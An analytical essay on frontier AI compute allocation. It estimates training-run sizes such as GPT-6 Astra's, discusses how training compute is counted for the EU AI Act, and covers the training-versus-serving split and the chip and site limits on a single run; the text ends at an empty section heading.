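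OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that its development involved the company's largest training run "by far" and called it "the first time we've pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs" at the Stargate site in Texas (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, described the hardware as Grace Blackwell systems (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, 2026).

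Given the number of chips, Clark's prediction was almost certainly right. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Astra's cluster of 100,000 is equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4.5 works out to about 63,000 H100s for 122 days, or 7.7 million H100-days. At the same utilization, Astra's cluster would do that much work in 31 days. It would take 66 days to match the top of the GPT-4.5 range, 16.5 million H100-days, and frontier labs usually pretrain for longer than that.

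Astra's actual size is much less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion, but gives no source for the duration. The cost is 100,000 chips multiplied by that duration and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, so it isn't independent evidence. At 30% utilization and 16-bit precision, 100,000 chips running for that long would perform 6e26 to 8e26 FLOP.

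Those numbers may conflict with another outsider's estimate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was that large, a run of 8e26 FLOP could not have been OpenAI's largest. Either the guess about GPT-5.5 is too high, or OpenAI trained Astra for longer or more efficiently than assumed here. Training at 8-bit precision, for example, would roughly double the chips' peak speed.

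It is also unclear whether Astra was larger for the reason Epoch AI gave. Clark's remark was about pretraining, so at least that stage used a larger cluster than before. OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning grew.

### Choices that change the count

Anyone estimating a run's size has to answer four questions about what to include, and the right answers depend on the estimate's purpose. Someone judging how capable a model might be wants to include everything that contributed to the model, while someone estimating how a lab divides its chips needs to count every chip-hour exactly once.

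**Generated training data.** A lab may use one model to write text and then train another on it. If the two models are the same size, writing a token takes a third as much compute as training on it once. But labs discard much of what they generate. If the lab keeps only one token in five, writing the data takes 1.7 times as much compute as training on it. When working out how a lab divides its chips, it is better to count this work as other development compute than as part of the run, because the lab can finish it months earlier and at other sites, and can use the same data for several models.

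Attempts generated within reinforcement learning, however, and the grading of those attempts count as part of the run, because each update depends on attempts that the latest or a very recent version of the model has just produced.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, for the first time at OpenAI, other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training. The compute those models used counts as part of the run if they graded Astra's attempts, but is better counted as monitoring if they only checked for misbehavior.

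Epoch AI asks whether the training compute of a small, distilled model should include the compute for the larger "teacher" model that wrote its data. Including it gives a better idea of how much compute it took to create the small model's abilities. But if a teacher has ten students, adding its compute to each would count it ten times, and the total for a lab's models could exceed all the compute the lab has.

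**Repeated post-training.** A lab can keep training one base model and release the results under new names. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* raises the possibility that GPT-5.5's base model reaches 1.3e27 FLOP only with the further training for GPT-5.6. Whether that counts as one large run or two smaller ones depends on how a run is defined. If the later version continues from the earlier one's weights, its cumulative total includes both rounds, while the lab's spending in any one year includes only the work done that year.

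**Several models on one base.** A lab may also turn one base model into a chat model, a coding model and a reasoning model. All three build on the same pretraining, which the lab ran only once, so a sum of the compute for its final runs should count that pretraining once, as Denain and Wu's does. The largest run would be the pretraining plus the post-training of whichever model had the most.

A narrower count can be better for comparing training methods. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) plots its results both with and without the shared pretraining compute, because subtracting it makes differences in the later stages easier to see. The remaining compute covers mid-training and reinforcement learning, including both generation and updates. In some of these experiments, the reinforcement-learning updates also use mid-training data, so the compute can't be divided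 cleanly between the two stages.

To estimate how much of a lab's compute one run can take, it is most useful to count the pretraining and post-training behind one release, including the compute used to generate and grade the model's attempts during training. This total excludes separate data generation, teacher models and sibling models, which still count toward development compute.

### One project, several run sizes

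*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the pretraining compute of two models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, that comes to

$$6 \times 49 \times 10^9 \times 33 \times 10^{12} \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The other rows of the table are hypothetical additions that show how the total changes. In these rows, each round of post-training takes 10% as much compute as pretraining, about what DeepSeek reported for V3.2. A model of V4-Pro's size generates 25 trillion tokens of training data, and the lab keeps 5 trillion of them.

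| Compute included | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.7e24 | 9.7e24 |
| Post-training for the first release | 1.0e24 | 1.07e25 |
| Another round for a later release | 1.0e24 | 1.16e25 |
| Generated training data | 2.5e24 | 1.41e25 |

The broadest total is 45% larger than the narrowest. The lab used four-fifths of the compute for generated data on text it threw away. If each round of post-training had used as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's chart showed for Grok 4, the first three rows would total 9.7e24, 1.9e25 and 2.9e25. The count through the later release would then be three times the pretraining figure.

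Including a teacher's compute makes an even bigger difference. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took 2.5e24 FLOP to pretrain. If the lab had distilled it from the first release of V4-Pro, adding the teacher's 1.07e25 would raise V4-Flash's total to 1.32e25, more than five times as much. Summing the two models' totals would then count the teacher twice and give 2.4e25, although the lab had used only 1.32e25 on both.

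### How the EU counts

The EU's AI Act counts training compute broadly because the count is meant to identify models that may be unusually capable. A general-purpose model faces extra obligations if it poses "systemic risk", and the law presumes it has the relevant capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines on these rules include an annex on training compute (European Commission, 2025). The draft guidelines date from 18 July 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025).

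According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count all computing resources that contribute directly to parameter updates, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. By that wording, an experiment on a separate model that the lab then discards would not count, because it updates different parameters. Synthetic data generation fits the wording less clearly, because it doesn't itself update any parameters. A lab may also find it hard to assign data-generation compute to a particular model, especially if it discards most of the generated text or uses it more than once.

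*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the guidelines also include the original model's compute in the count for a distilled model. A small version of a large model therefore still counts as general-purpose if the large one did. This is harmless when each model is assessed separately, but adding up the totals to estimate a lab's compute would count the original model's compute more than once.

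Whether V4-Pro exceeds the 1e25 FLOP threshold can depend on what counts as part of the run. Its pretraining alone is estimated at just under that, and adding more than about 3% would put it over. Adding 10% for post-training brings the total to 1.07e25, and also counting the invented figure for data generation brings it to 1.3e25. The rule of six is only approximate, so pretraining alone could also exceed the threshold.

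Developers can make the estimate by tracking chip usage or by calculating the operations from the model's architecture, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. For reinforcement learning, the chip method needs a utilization figure measured during that stage. Using the pretraining figure would overstate the stage's FLOP by a factor of about 2 to 7, judging by the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges.

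Once a model meets the threshold, or the developer expects it to, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimated compute and the method behind it. This estimate would be valuable evidence, but an analyst would have to subtract the compute for data generation and any teacher model before using it as $C$ in the run-size identity.

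## Why labs choose the split they do

A lab can improve its model's answers by training the model more or by using more compute to answer each question. Because the two are partly interchangeable, the lab can look for the cheapest mix that reaches the quality it wants. A simple calculation suggests spending similar amounts on training and inference, but it leaves out experiments and assumes the lab knows how much demand it will face.

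### Trading training compute for serving compute

A lab can reduce the compute it needs for serving by training a smaller model on more data. A model with half the parameters takes about half as much compute to run, and longer training can make up for its smaller size. A lab can also use less compute for training and more for inference, improving the model's answers by having it reason at length first or by generating many attempts and keeping the best.

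Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that, as a rule of thumb, one of these methods can cut either training or inference compute about tenfold in exchange for increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies this to an even trade, tenfold for tenfold. Under that assumption, suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to serve it. If it trains with 10 units instead, serving also takes 10, and the total falls from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality.

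To find the cheapest mix in general, let $T$ be the compute for training a model (not the duration, as in the run-size identity) and $S$ the compute for serving it over its lifetime. Suppose that quality stays the same as long as $T^a \times S^b$ stays the same. Raising $T$ by 1% then lets the lab cut $S$ by about $a/b$ percent. The extra training costs $0.01\,T$, and the cut saves $0.01\,(a/b)\,S$. If the saving is larger than the cost, the lab should train more, and if it is smaller, the lab should train less. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

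$$\frac{T}{S} = \frac{a}{b}$$

Training's share of the total is therefore $a/(a+b)$, and equal exponents give an even split.

Missing this optimum wastes little compute unless the lab misses it by a lot. If a tenfold increase in training allowed a hundredfold cut in serving, $a$ would be twice $b$, and two-thirds of the compute should go to training. An even split would need only 6% more compute. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, an even split would be best, a 70/30 split would need 9% more compute, and a 90/10 split would need 67% more. So a lab has a strong reason to avoid a 90/10 split but very little reason to prefer a 50% training share to a 65% one.

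The result also holds when training and serving have different costs per FLOP. Serving often uses chips less efficiently than training. A lab that minimizes its total chip-hours or total spending still ends up with the ratio $a/b$, but measured in chip-hours or dollars rather than FLOP. An even split of spending could therefore go with a very uneven split of FLOP.

The exponents have to come from experiments. The table takes the largest trades that Villalobos and Atkinson found and applies the formula to each.

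| Method | Training compute | Serving compute | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 16 times as much | One-fifth | 37% |
| Removing unimportant parameters (largest scale tested) | 5 times as much | One-tenth | 59% |
| Many attempts, costly to check | One-tenth | 28 times as much | 59% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | One-thousandth | A million times as much | 67% |

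These shares are rough because they use the average rate over a whole trade, while the optimum depends on the rate at the lab's current position. But none of them is close to 10% or 90%. Training would take ten times as much compute as serving, or a tenth as much, only if one exponent were ten times the other.

The 2023 estimates predate reasoning models, but a later comparison roughly agrees with them. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* looks at scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To match a model with ten times its training compute, a model needed 1.6 million tokens of inference instead of 111,300. That is a ratio of about 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude, though MIRI gives it as 1.4. The ratio implies a training share of 54% if each token takes the same compute on both models, and a lower share if the model with less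 training compute was also smaller.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the choice of model size. The Chinchilla rule (DeepMind, 2022) gives the model size that takes the least compute to train to a given quality, but ignores the compute needed to serve the model. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for customers. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data gives that quality with 28% less total compute. Those figures imply that training's share of the total rises from about a third to 57%.

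Sardana and colleagues tested whether such long training works in practice by training 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. But formulas fitted to ordinary training lengths overestimated the gains from very long training, so a lab that relied on them would make its model too small.

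Smaller models also take less compute to run many times on the same question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues included these repeated attempts in the calculation in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), and found that the best model is even smaller and trained for even longer. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so the result is most relevant where answers are easy to check. They fitted their formulas to 106 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

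### Where the calculation breaks down

Epoch AI says labs can often trade training compute against serving compute over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that. If a lab has already made its model as small as is useful and demand keeps growing, serving will take more compute than the formula suggests.

More basically, the formula covers one model's lifetime, while a lab's accounts cover a year. In any year, the lab serves models it has already trained and trains models it will serve later. If each generation takes three times the compute of the last, a lab that uses as much compute to serve each model as to train it will still be using 75% of its compute for training at any given time.

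Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more extreme example in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In one year, a company spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, that model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, while the company spends $10 billion training its successor. Training and serving the first model cost the same over its lifetime, but training takes 91% of the company's compute spending in the second year. Amodei stressed that the numbers were illustrative. He expects the gap to narrow once the cost of each new model stops rising so fast.

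The formula also leaves out the effect of the model's quality on demand. Epoch AI and Sardana and colleagues both assume that the developer knows before training how much customers will use the model.

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) model a lab that chooses its model size, training data and sales to maximize profit. Each potential customer needs a minimum quality, so better training brings in more customers. How much training pays off depends on how quickly the gains in demand shrink as quality rises. Under their default assumption, the most profitable training budget grows at most 4.1-fold a year. They compare this with fivefold annual growth in actual training compute and conclude that labs are increasing their training too fast to maximize profit.

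That comparison seems to mix units, because the fivefold figure measures FLOP and the limit applies to dollars. Hao and Merrill assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute each year, so fivefold growth in FLOP means about 3.6-fold growth in spending, which is below their limit. Staying below the limit doesn't prove that labs spend the right amount, because the limit is only an upper bound. The model also has a single seller, and competition could push labs to train more than a monopolist would.

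### Experiments and the marginal rule

Experiments are the largest omission from the even-split argument. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs, $4.5 billion on other development work and $2 billion on serving. On these figures, the split is uneven whether training means only the final runs, which cost a quarter as much as serving, or all development, which cost two and a half times as much.

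The more general rule is to move chips between uses until the last chip is worth the same in each. If $V$ is the value to the lab of all its work and $X$ is the compute for experiments, the best split satisfies

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial S} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial X}$$

Each term is the value of one more unit of compute in that use. If a chip would add more value in experiments than in serving, the lab should move it to experiments, and keep moving chips until one more would add the same value in either use. Chips usually add less value as a use gets more of them, so the lab reaches this point before one use has all the chips.

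The earlier formula is a special case of this rule. If value depends on $T^a \times S^b \times X^c$, the optimal split of compute among the three uses is $a : b : c$. OpenAI's 2024 spending would then be optimal if the exponents were roughly in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9. Experiments could have the largest exponent because one experiment can improve more than one model. A finding that cuts the compute needed for a given quality by 10% saves money on every later run that uses it, and possibly on serving too. But OpenAI may also have been far from the optimum in 2024.

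The rule helps explain some of what labs do. The last chip assigned to serving is worth much less at night, when fewer customers are working, so Anthropic can gain by using some serving chips for training in the evening.

The marginal rule also gives a way to estimate how highly a lab values research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. If a chip-hour costs $2, using it for serving brings in about $13. Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, so if it followed the rule, its last chip-hour of research should also have been worth about $13 in future benefits.

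The true figure is probably lower, because revenue per chip-hour is an average and the customers Anthropic couldn't serve may have been willing to pay less. Some may also have been subscribers who reached a usage limit, and they had already paid for the month. But the estimate shows that a lab can give up a lot of immediate revenue by keeping chips for development.

### Will serving take most of the compute?

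The best argument for devoting compute to serving is that a lab trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. As more people use AI and give it longer tasks, serving should grow much faster than training. Villalobos and Atkinson noted in 2023 that running a model often costs far more in total than training it.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how fast token demand and supply are growing. It first estimates how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate depends heavily on how much text the model reads before it replies.

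| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

For a given model and length of request, Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. It estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. That range comes from assuming that all software engineers who use AI daily use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has one estimate of the total across all providers.

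If demand did grow tenfold a year, serving's share of compute could rise quickly. By Epoch AI's later estimates, capacity for long agentic tasks grew about 1.8 times as fast as computing power over a year. At that rate, serving ten times as many tokens would take about 5.7 times as much computing power. If a lab's total compute grew fourfold a year, serving's share would rise from a third to nearly half in one year and to about two-thirds in two.

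But the demand figures are weak evidence for such a forecast, and Epoch AI calls them highly uncertain. They don't show how large the models producing the tokens are, and many of Google's tokens are probably short search summaries. Apple's figure is a spending limit for some engineers, not their typical use. Better software and smaller models could meet much of the growth with far fewer chips than a trillion-parameter model would need.

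A shortage also doesn't have to raise the share of compute that goes to serving, because a lab can raise prices, limit use or move customers to a smaller model. Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise while everyday users shift to cheaper ones. The leading labs can also get more chips by outbidding other users. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world's total in 2026.

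The company accounts don't show a general move toward serving. The share of compute used for serving seems to have risen at OpenAI but fallen at Anthropic, even though Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year. Demand can evidently grow very fast without forcing a lab to use most of its chips to serve customers.

### Amodei's case for a lasting balance

Amodei expects labs to keep devoting a substantial share of their compute to both training and serving customers. A lab that served no customers would have no revenue and would struggle to raise money or buy compute for the next year, while a lab that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he claimed only that the split would be "not 5%, not 95%." He used 50% as an example, but said this was not exactly Anthropic's target and would probably vary over time.

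His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why a lab that expected rapid progress wouldn't put far more than half of its compute into research and give up its profits. Amodei answered that the returns to training are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of compute yields roughly the same improvement. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and raises the share for training from $50 billion to $70 billion. That pays for only 1.4 times as much training, which is about two and a half months of growth if frontier runs grow fivefold a year. The lab might get more from the extra $20 billion by serving customers or hiring better engineers.

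This is the marginal rule with one assumption about the shape of the returns. It explains why the split shouldn't be extreme, but it doesn't determine where in the middle it should be. If rival labs are close, a lead of two and a half months might be very valuable.

Amodei also argued that a lab doesn't fully control its split. It buys compute first, with some target in mind, and the share that goes to serving then depends on demand. In his example, shown in the middle row of the table, the lab expects to use $50 billion of its $100 billion of compute for serving, which would support $150 billion of revenue. The other two rows apply the same ratio of revenue to serving compute at lower and higher demand.

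| Compute needed to meet demand | Left for training and research | Revenue | Profit after compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $225 billion | $125 billion |

On this account, unexpectedly high demand makes a lab more profitable but leaves less compute for research, while low demand leaves plenty of compute for research but causes the lab to lose money. The lab breaks even when a third of its compute goes to serving.

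Anthropic's results in 2026 fit this account badly. Demand exceeded its capacity, yet the share of its compute spending that went to serving fell. Anthropic protected its research and left some demand unmet. In the third quarter it also bought a lot of compute at short notice and made an operating loss. The lab in the example can't buy more compute once demand becomes clear.

The broader prediction that the split falls somewhere in the middle fits what is known about OpenAI and Anthropic. But almost any plausible split would fit it, so it does little to help someone choose between 50% and 70%.

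### Could automated research pull compute back inside?

A third view is that labs will increasingly use their best models for their own research instead of selling access to them. A lab today needs skilled people to design and run its experiments. If models could do that work, the lab could use its spare chips to do the work of additional researchers. Patel argued to Amodei that an AI lab could use such models to make further progress even if other companies were slow to adopt them.

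A formula from Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows how strong the incentive to move compute from customers to research could be. Gan assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the productivity of the research model times the square root of the compute for research, so doubling the compute makes research only 1.4 times as fast. But if models made research ten times as productive, the lab could increase its research compute 100-fold before an additional chip sped up research as little as it did originally. No lab has that many spare chips, so it would want to take as many as possible from its customers.

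That conclusion holds only if the value of serving stays the same, and it would probably rise. A model that can do AI research can also do other difficult work, so customers would pay more for it. If the last chip became ten times as valuable in both research and serving, the split wouldn't change. Research's share of compute grows only if models improve at AI research faster than at work customers pay for, or if customers are slow to adopt them.

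*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how labs use their compute, partly for this reason. If a lab's internal inference grows relative to its inference for customers, that could be a sign of automated research. Internal inference alone would be less informative, since it would also rise as the company grew.

Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew rapidly during 2026, which may be such a sign, although it started from a small base and includes ordinary office work. The evidence is strong enough to take the third view seriously, but not to predict how far the shift will go.

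Automated research wouldn't necessarily make the largest training run bigger. The models doing the research need chips, and so do the experiments they propose. Development could then take a growing share of a lab's compute, leaving a smaller share for the final run.

### When forecasts are wrong

Labs can't move directly to the optimal split, because they have to commit to much of their compute long before they know what they will need. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it takes "a year or two" to build and reserve data centers. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

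A cautious lab therefore buys less compute than its most optimistic forecast would require. If demand does grow that fast, the lab runs short of chips and has to give either its customers or its researchers less than they want. Anthropic has reduced usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times, according to Epoch AI. Moving use to quieter hours lets the lab serve more people without permanently taking chips from training.

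A lab can also wrongly forecast the kind of capacity it will need. According to Gan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that no longer suits it. A site built for one huge training run might be poorly suited to serving customers, so the lab might keep training there even though a chip would be worth more in serving.

### Promised shares for safety

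Part of the split could be set in advance. Gan writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for superintelligence alignment (keeping control of AI systems far more capable than people).

OpenAI's promise covered 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Because its compute was growing fast, this was a far smaller commitment than 20% of each year's compute would have been. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 21,000, or just over 1% of the 1.74 million it had two years later. The promise may have covered more, because secured compute could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. But even five times as much would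 have been only about 6% of the stock at the end of 2025.

Such promises are also hard to check. Safety research can improve a model's abilities too, so a lab has some freedom in deciding what counts as safety research.

The largest training run a lab can do depends partly on which other uses give up compute when safety research gets more. Gan assumes a lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Doubling safety's share by taking compute from customers would cut their compute by 11% and leave capability research unchanged. Taking it from capability research instead would cut that research's compute by 10% and slow its pace by about 5%, if pace scales with the square root of compute.

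In Gan's model, capability research is the cheaper source when it takes more than about 64% of the compute, even if customers could later use all the chips it frees. Gan argues that one frontier lab meets this condition, since its accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure, which seems to be Anthropic's, includes free users, internal use and safety research. Development and internal use together made up at least 66%, so capability research alone could be above or below 64%.

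### Pauses

Safety decisions can also change the split abruptly. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August 2026. During such a hold, a lab can lend the chips to customers, use them for smaller experiments or leave them idle. Its accounts may not show whether it ran experiments or left the chips idle, because it pays for the chips either way and could record the cost under research and development in both cases.

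Delaying a training run lowers its share of the year's compute if part of the run moves into the next year or the lab shortens the run. But a delay can also make the run larger, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. If that stock grows fourfold a year, a four-week delay adds about 11% to the compute used by a run with the same duration and the same share of the chips.

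## How many chips one run can use, and for how long

A lab may be unable to give half of its chips to one training run, because its chips are at many sites and come from several makers, while ordinary pretraining requires all the chips in a run to exchange data every few seconds. The length of a run is also limited, because a lab that trains for too long ends up with a model trained on old chips with old methods.

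### What the chips exchange

In each step of pretraining, the chips process a batch of text, work out how every parameter should change, and update the parameters before starting the next batch. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the training software divides the work among several chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) describe four ways to do this in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*.

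In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of the batch. At the end of each training step, the groups combine the changes they have computed, called gradients, so the copies stay identical. Each group receives about two numbers per parameter per step, almost regardless of the number of groups.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so chips must exchange partial results many times per step. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and expert parallelism does the same with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. In both, chips send each other intermediate results for the tokens they process.

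Labs usually combine these methods. They use tensor parallelism among chips with very fast connections, often in the same rack, and data parallelism between larger groups, which need to communicate only once per step. A single site suits all four methods because short, fast links keep the chips from sitting idle.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Adding chips can shorten a step only while each chip still has enough work to do. A lab can add work to each step by using a larger batch, but beyond the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the update.

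Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a hypothetical run on 3.7 million Blackwell chips drawing 10 GW. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, for which Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, or about 300 per chip. At that batch size, the run takes 1.8 million steps, so each step can last at most 4.8 seconds if training is to finish in 100 days.

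With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch size, 63 million tokens, the same run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, barely longer than the 0.22 seconds that Epoch AI's design budgets for combining the gradients. Very large runs are therefore practical only if the critical batch size keeps growing with the amount of training data, as Epoch AI assumes.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that in a three-month run with most 2024 technology, utilization starts to fall at about 1e28 FLOP. Special high-bandwidth connections between servers raise that threshold to about 1e30. At about 1e31, the run becomes impossible because small delays in sending data add up over all the layers and steps. Larger batches, or models with fewer but wider layers, would raise these limits.

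These results come from a theoretical model, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to do somewhat worse. Still, 1e28 FLOP in three months would take about 4.3 million H100s at 30% utilization. That is roughly three times the highest estimate for any site operating in late 2026, so a lab would run out of chips at one site before it reached this limit.

### Failures

A large run also loses time whenever a chip fails. According to Google's *What happens when one machine dies*, the usual remedy is to stop the job, find replacement machines and restart from the last saved copy of the model, which loses all the training steps since that copy. An "elastic" system instead drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest.

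*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates what share of a cluster's time goes into useful training steps if each chip fails once a year on average. The last column of the table shows the results when the chips are divided into eight groups, each of which can keep training without the others.

| Chips | Average time between failures | Full restart | Elastic | Eight independent groups |
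|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

With full restarts, increasing the number of chips 16-fold, from 150,000 to 2.4 million, only quadruples the useful work they do. With eight independent groups, it increases useful work 13-fold.

The simulated failure rate is deliberately high. By comparison, *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) notes that Meta could not train its OPT model for more than one or two days at a time on 128 servers. If each server had eight chips, that is one interruption for every three to six years of chip time. Newer chips may be more or less reliable.

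Some utilization figures cover only the periods when training was progressing. Using one of these in the run-size identity gives too high an estimate unless the figure is multiplied by the share of time spent on useful steps.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI defines a data center as one or more buildings with a shared owner or operator, usually less than 10 km apart. In September 2026, the largest data center it knew of was SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 946 MW of IT power. By November, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had passed it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

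Colossus 2 probably still has more compute than New Carlisle, because its Blackwell chips do more arithmetic per watt than Amazon's Trainium2 chips. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, 946 MW of Blackwells is about 1.14 million H100-equivalents, while 1,037 MW of Trainium2 is about 780,000. Musk's chip count for Colossus 2 implies about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. That is growth of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling about every seven months. The trend is based on only ten record-setting observations, and when Epoch AI varied them to reflect its uncertainty about each one, the annual growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

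Other measures have grown more slowly. The record for power at one site doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and more efficient chips account for the difference. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the same doubling time for the world's new AI computing capacity since 2024.

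Growth in the size of the largest site is likely to pause soon. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects growth to return to the trend after that, with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. During the pause, labs with smaller sites can still expand them toward the size of Colossus 2. For example, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would double to about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026.

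### How much of a lab's stock is in one place

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's chip stock at the end of 2025 with the largest site linked to the lab or its parent company in Epoch's data. All figures are in H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision.

| Lab | Whole stock | Largest site | Site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
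| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Temple, 170,000 | 17% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 1 or Colossus 2, 280,000 each | 46% |

If a run had to stay at one site, these percentages would be the largest share of a lab's chips it could use at once. At the end of 2025, a run using half of OpenAI's chips would have needed almost all the capacity at OpenAI's four largest sites. An estimate that assumes a run can use half of OpenAI's chips at once therefore also assumes that OpenAI can train across sites.

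The real limits are probably lower, because Microsoft also uses Fairwater Atlanta and some chips at any site may be serving customers or running experiments. Epoch AI warns that a lab might not use a whole data center as one training cluster, even if all its servers are networked.

One site's share of a lab's chips can change quickly when a new building opens. Meta's Prometheus site grew from 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 410,000 in mid-January 2026. The later figure would be 41% of the lab's year-end stock if the lab had the whole site. Dean included a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips in Anthropic's stock at the end of 2024. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the cluster would have made up three-quarters of the total he gave, but Epoch AI dates the first working capacity at New Carlisle, the cluster's site, to June 2025.

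OpenAI could have pretrained GPT-6 Astra at a single site, Abilene, and still had most of its chips free for other work. The pretraining cluster was equivalent to at least about 250,000 H100s, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for all of Abilene from December 2025 until May 2026, when the site doubled in size. A cluster of that size was about 14% of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025.

### Training across several sites

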